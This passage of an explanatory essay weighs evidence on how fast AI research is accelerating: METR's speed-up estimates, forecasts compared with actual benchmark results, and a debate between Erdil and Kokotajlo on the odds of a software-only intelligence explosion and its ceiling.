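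The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the speed of research. Cotra reasons that software progress must be two to three times as fast, to make up for chips that are not improving any faster. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much labour. She guesses that the figure is now about ten, because ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to her guess, though people often overestimate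 how much a tool helps them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as showing no strong diminishing returns so far. That seems fair, but the acceleration doesn't show that r is above 1. When a laboratory first hands work to AI, it gets a large increase in labour that it could not have hired. Davidson and Houlden rightly treat this initial speed-up separately from r. Even with r at 0.7, a laboratory's progress could double as it automated the work, then slow down once no human work was left to automate.

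The price of AI performance gives less direct evidence. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Some of this decline comes from better software, but cheaper chips and competition between companies also contribute. The estimate also measures the price of capabilities AI already has, which could keep falling for years after the best systems had stopped improving.

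Most forecasters expected AI progress to be slower than it was. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared their predictions, including his own, with what happened.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
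| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours long | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A few forecasts clearly overestimated the speed of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, their scenario of a very rapid takeoff, and later revised this to about 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output. AI can evidently improve very quickly at checkable tasks while the economy changes slowly, as one would expect if other limits apply outside the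 laboratory.

### The disagreement in November

In Patel's debate, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10% to 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50% and thought AI research would probably be fully automated in 2027. Kokotajlo expects present weaknesses, such as the large amount of data AI needs to learn something, to disappear quickly once that happens. Erdil counts this among the questions the evidence hasn't settled.

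They agreed that their probabilities are not very far apart, and that even the lower one is high enough to need a serious plan. Over three years, the outcome depends on r, on the supply of experiment compute, and on any ceiling close enough to slow progress soon, so neither forecast depends much on a distant ceiling.

Others doubt that takeoff speed deserves so much attention. Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that an explosion is not imminent, and Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, suspects that the debate is the wrong frame for AI safety. In the growth equation, r mainly determines how soon software gets close to K, the limit on how capable it can become. With the same high ceiling, a slow takeoff would eventually reach the same level as a fast one, but people would have longer to prepare.

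### Fast progress and a distant ceiling

*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a September discussion between three AI researchers, appeared under the headline "We're nowhere near the ceiling." The claim may be true, but rapid progress is poor evidence for it. If software is at 1% of its ceiling, growth is 1% slower than it would be without one. If it is at a millionth, growth is 0.0001% slower. METR's estimates of the recent acceleration differ by more than a factor of two, so they are too imprecise to tell these cases apart.

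Rapid progress doesn't rule out a nearby ceiling. Suppose that software has improved tenfold and its growth rate has risen by 47%. The equation gives this result with r at 1.2 and no ceiling, in which case progress keeps accelerating. It gives the same result with r at 2 and a ceiling less than twice the level already reached, so software can't double again.

More data would distinguish these two cases, because the second would slow sharply within the next doubling. A ceiling a thousand times higher would cause no visible slowdown until software had improved about a hundredfold.

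Children learn to talk from far less language than a leading AI model reads, so much more efficient learning from data is possible. The comparison is imperfect because evolution did some of the learning in advance, but it still suggests that AI software has room to improve before it reaches any ceiling. It gives only a minimum height for that ceiling, because nature offers no example of a mind that has reached the maximum.
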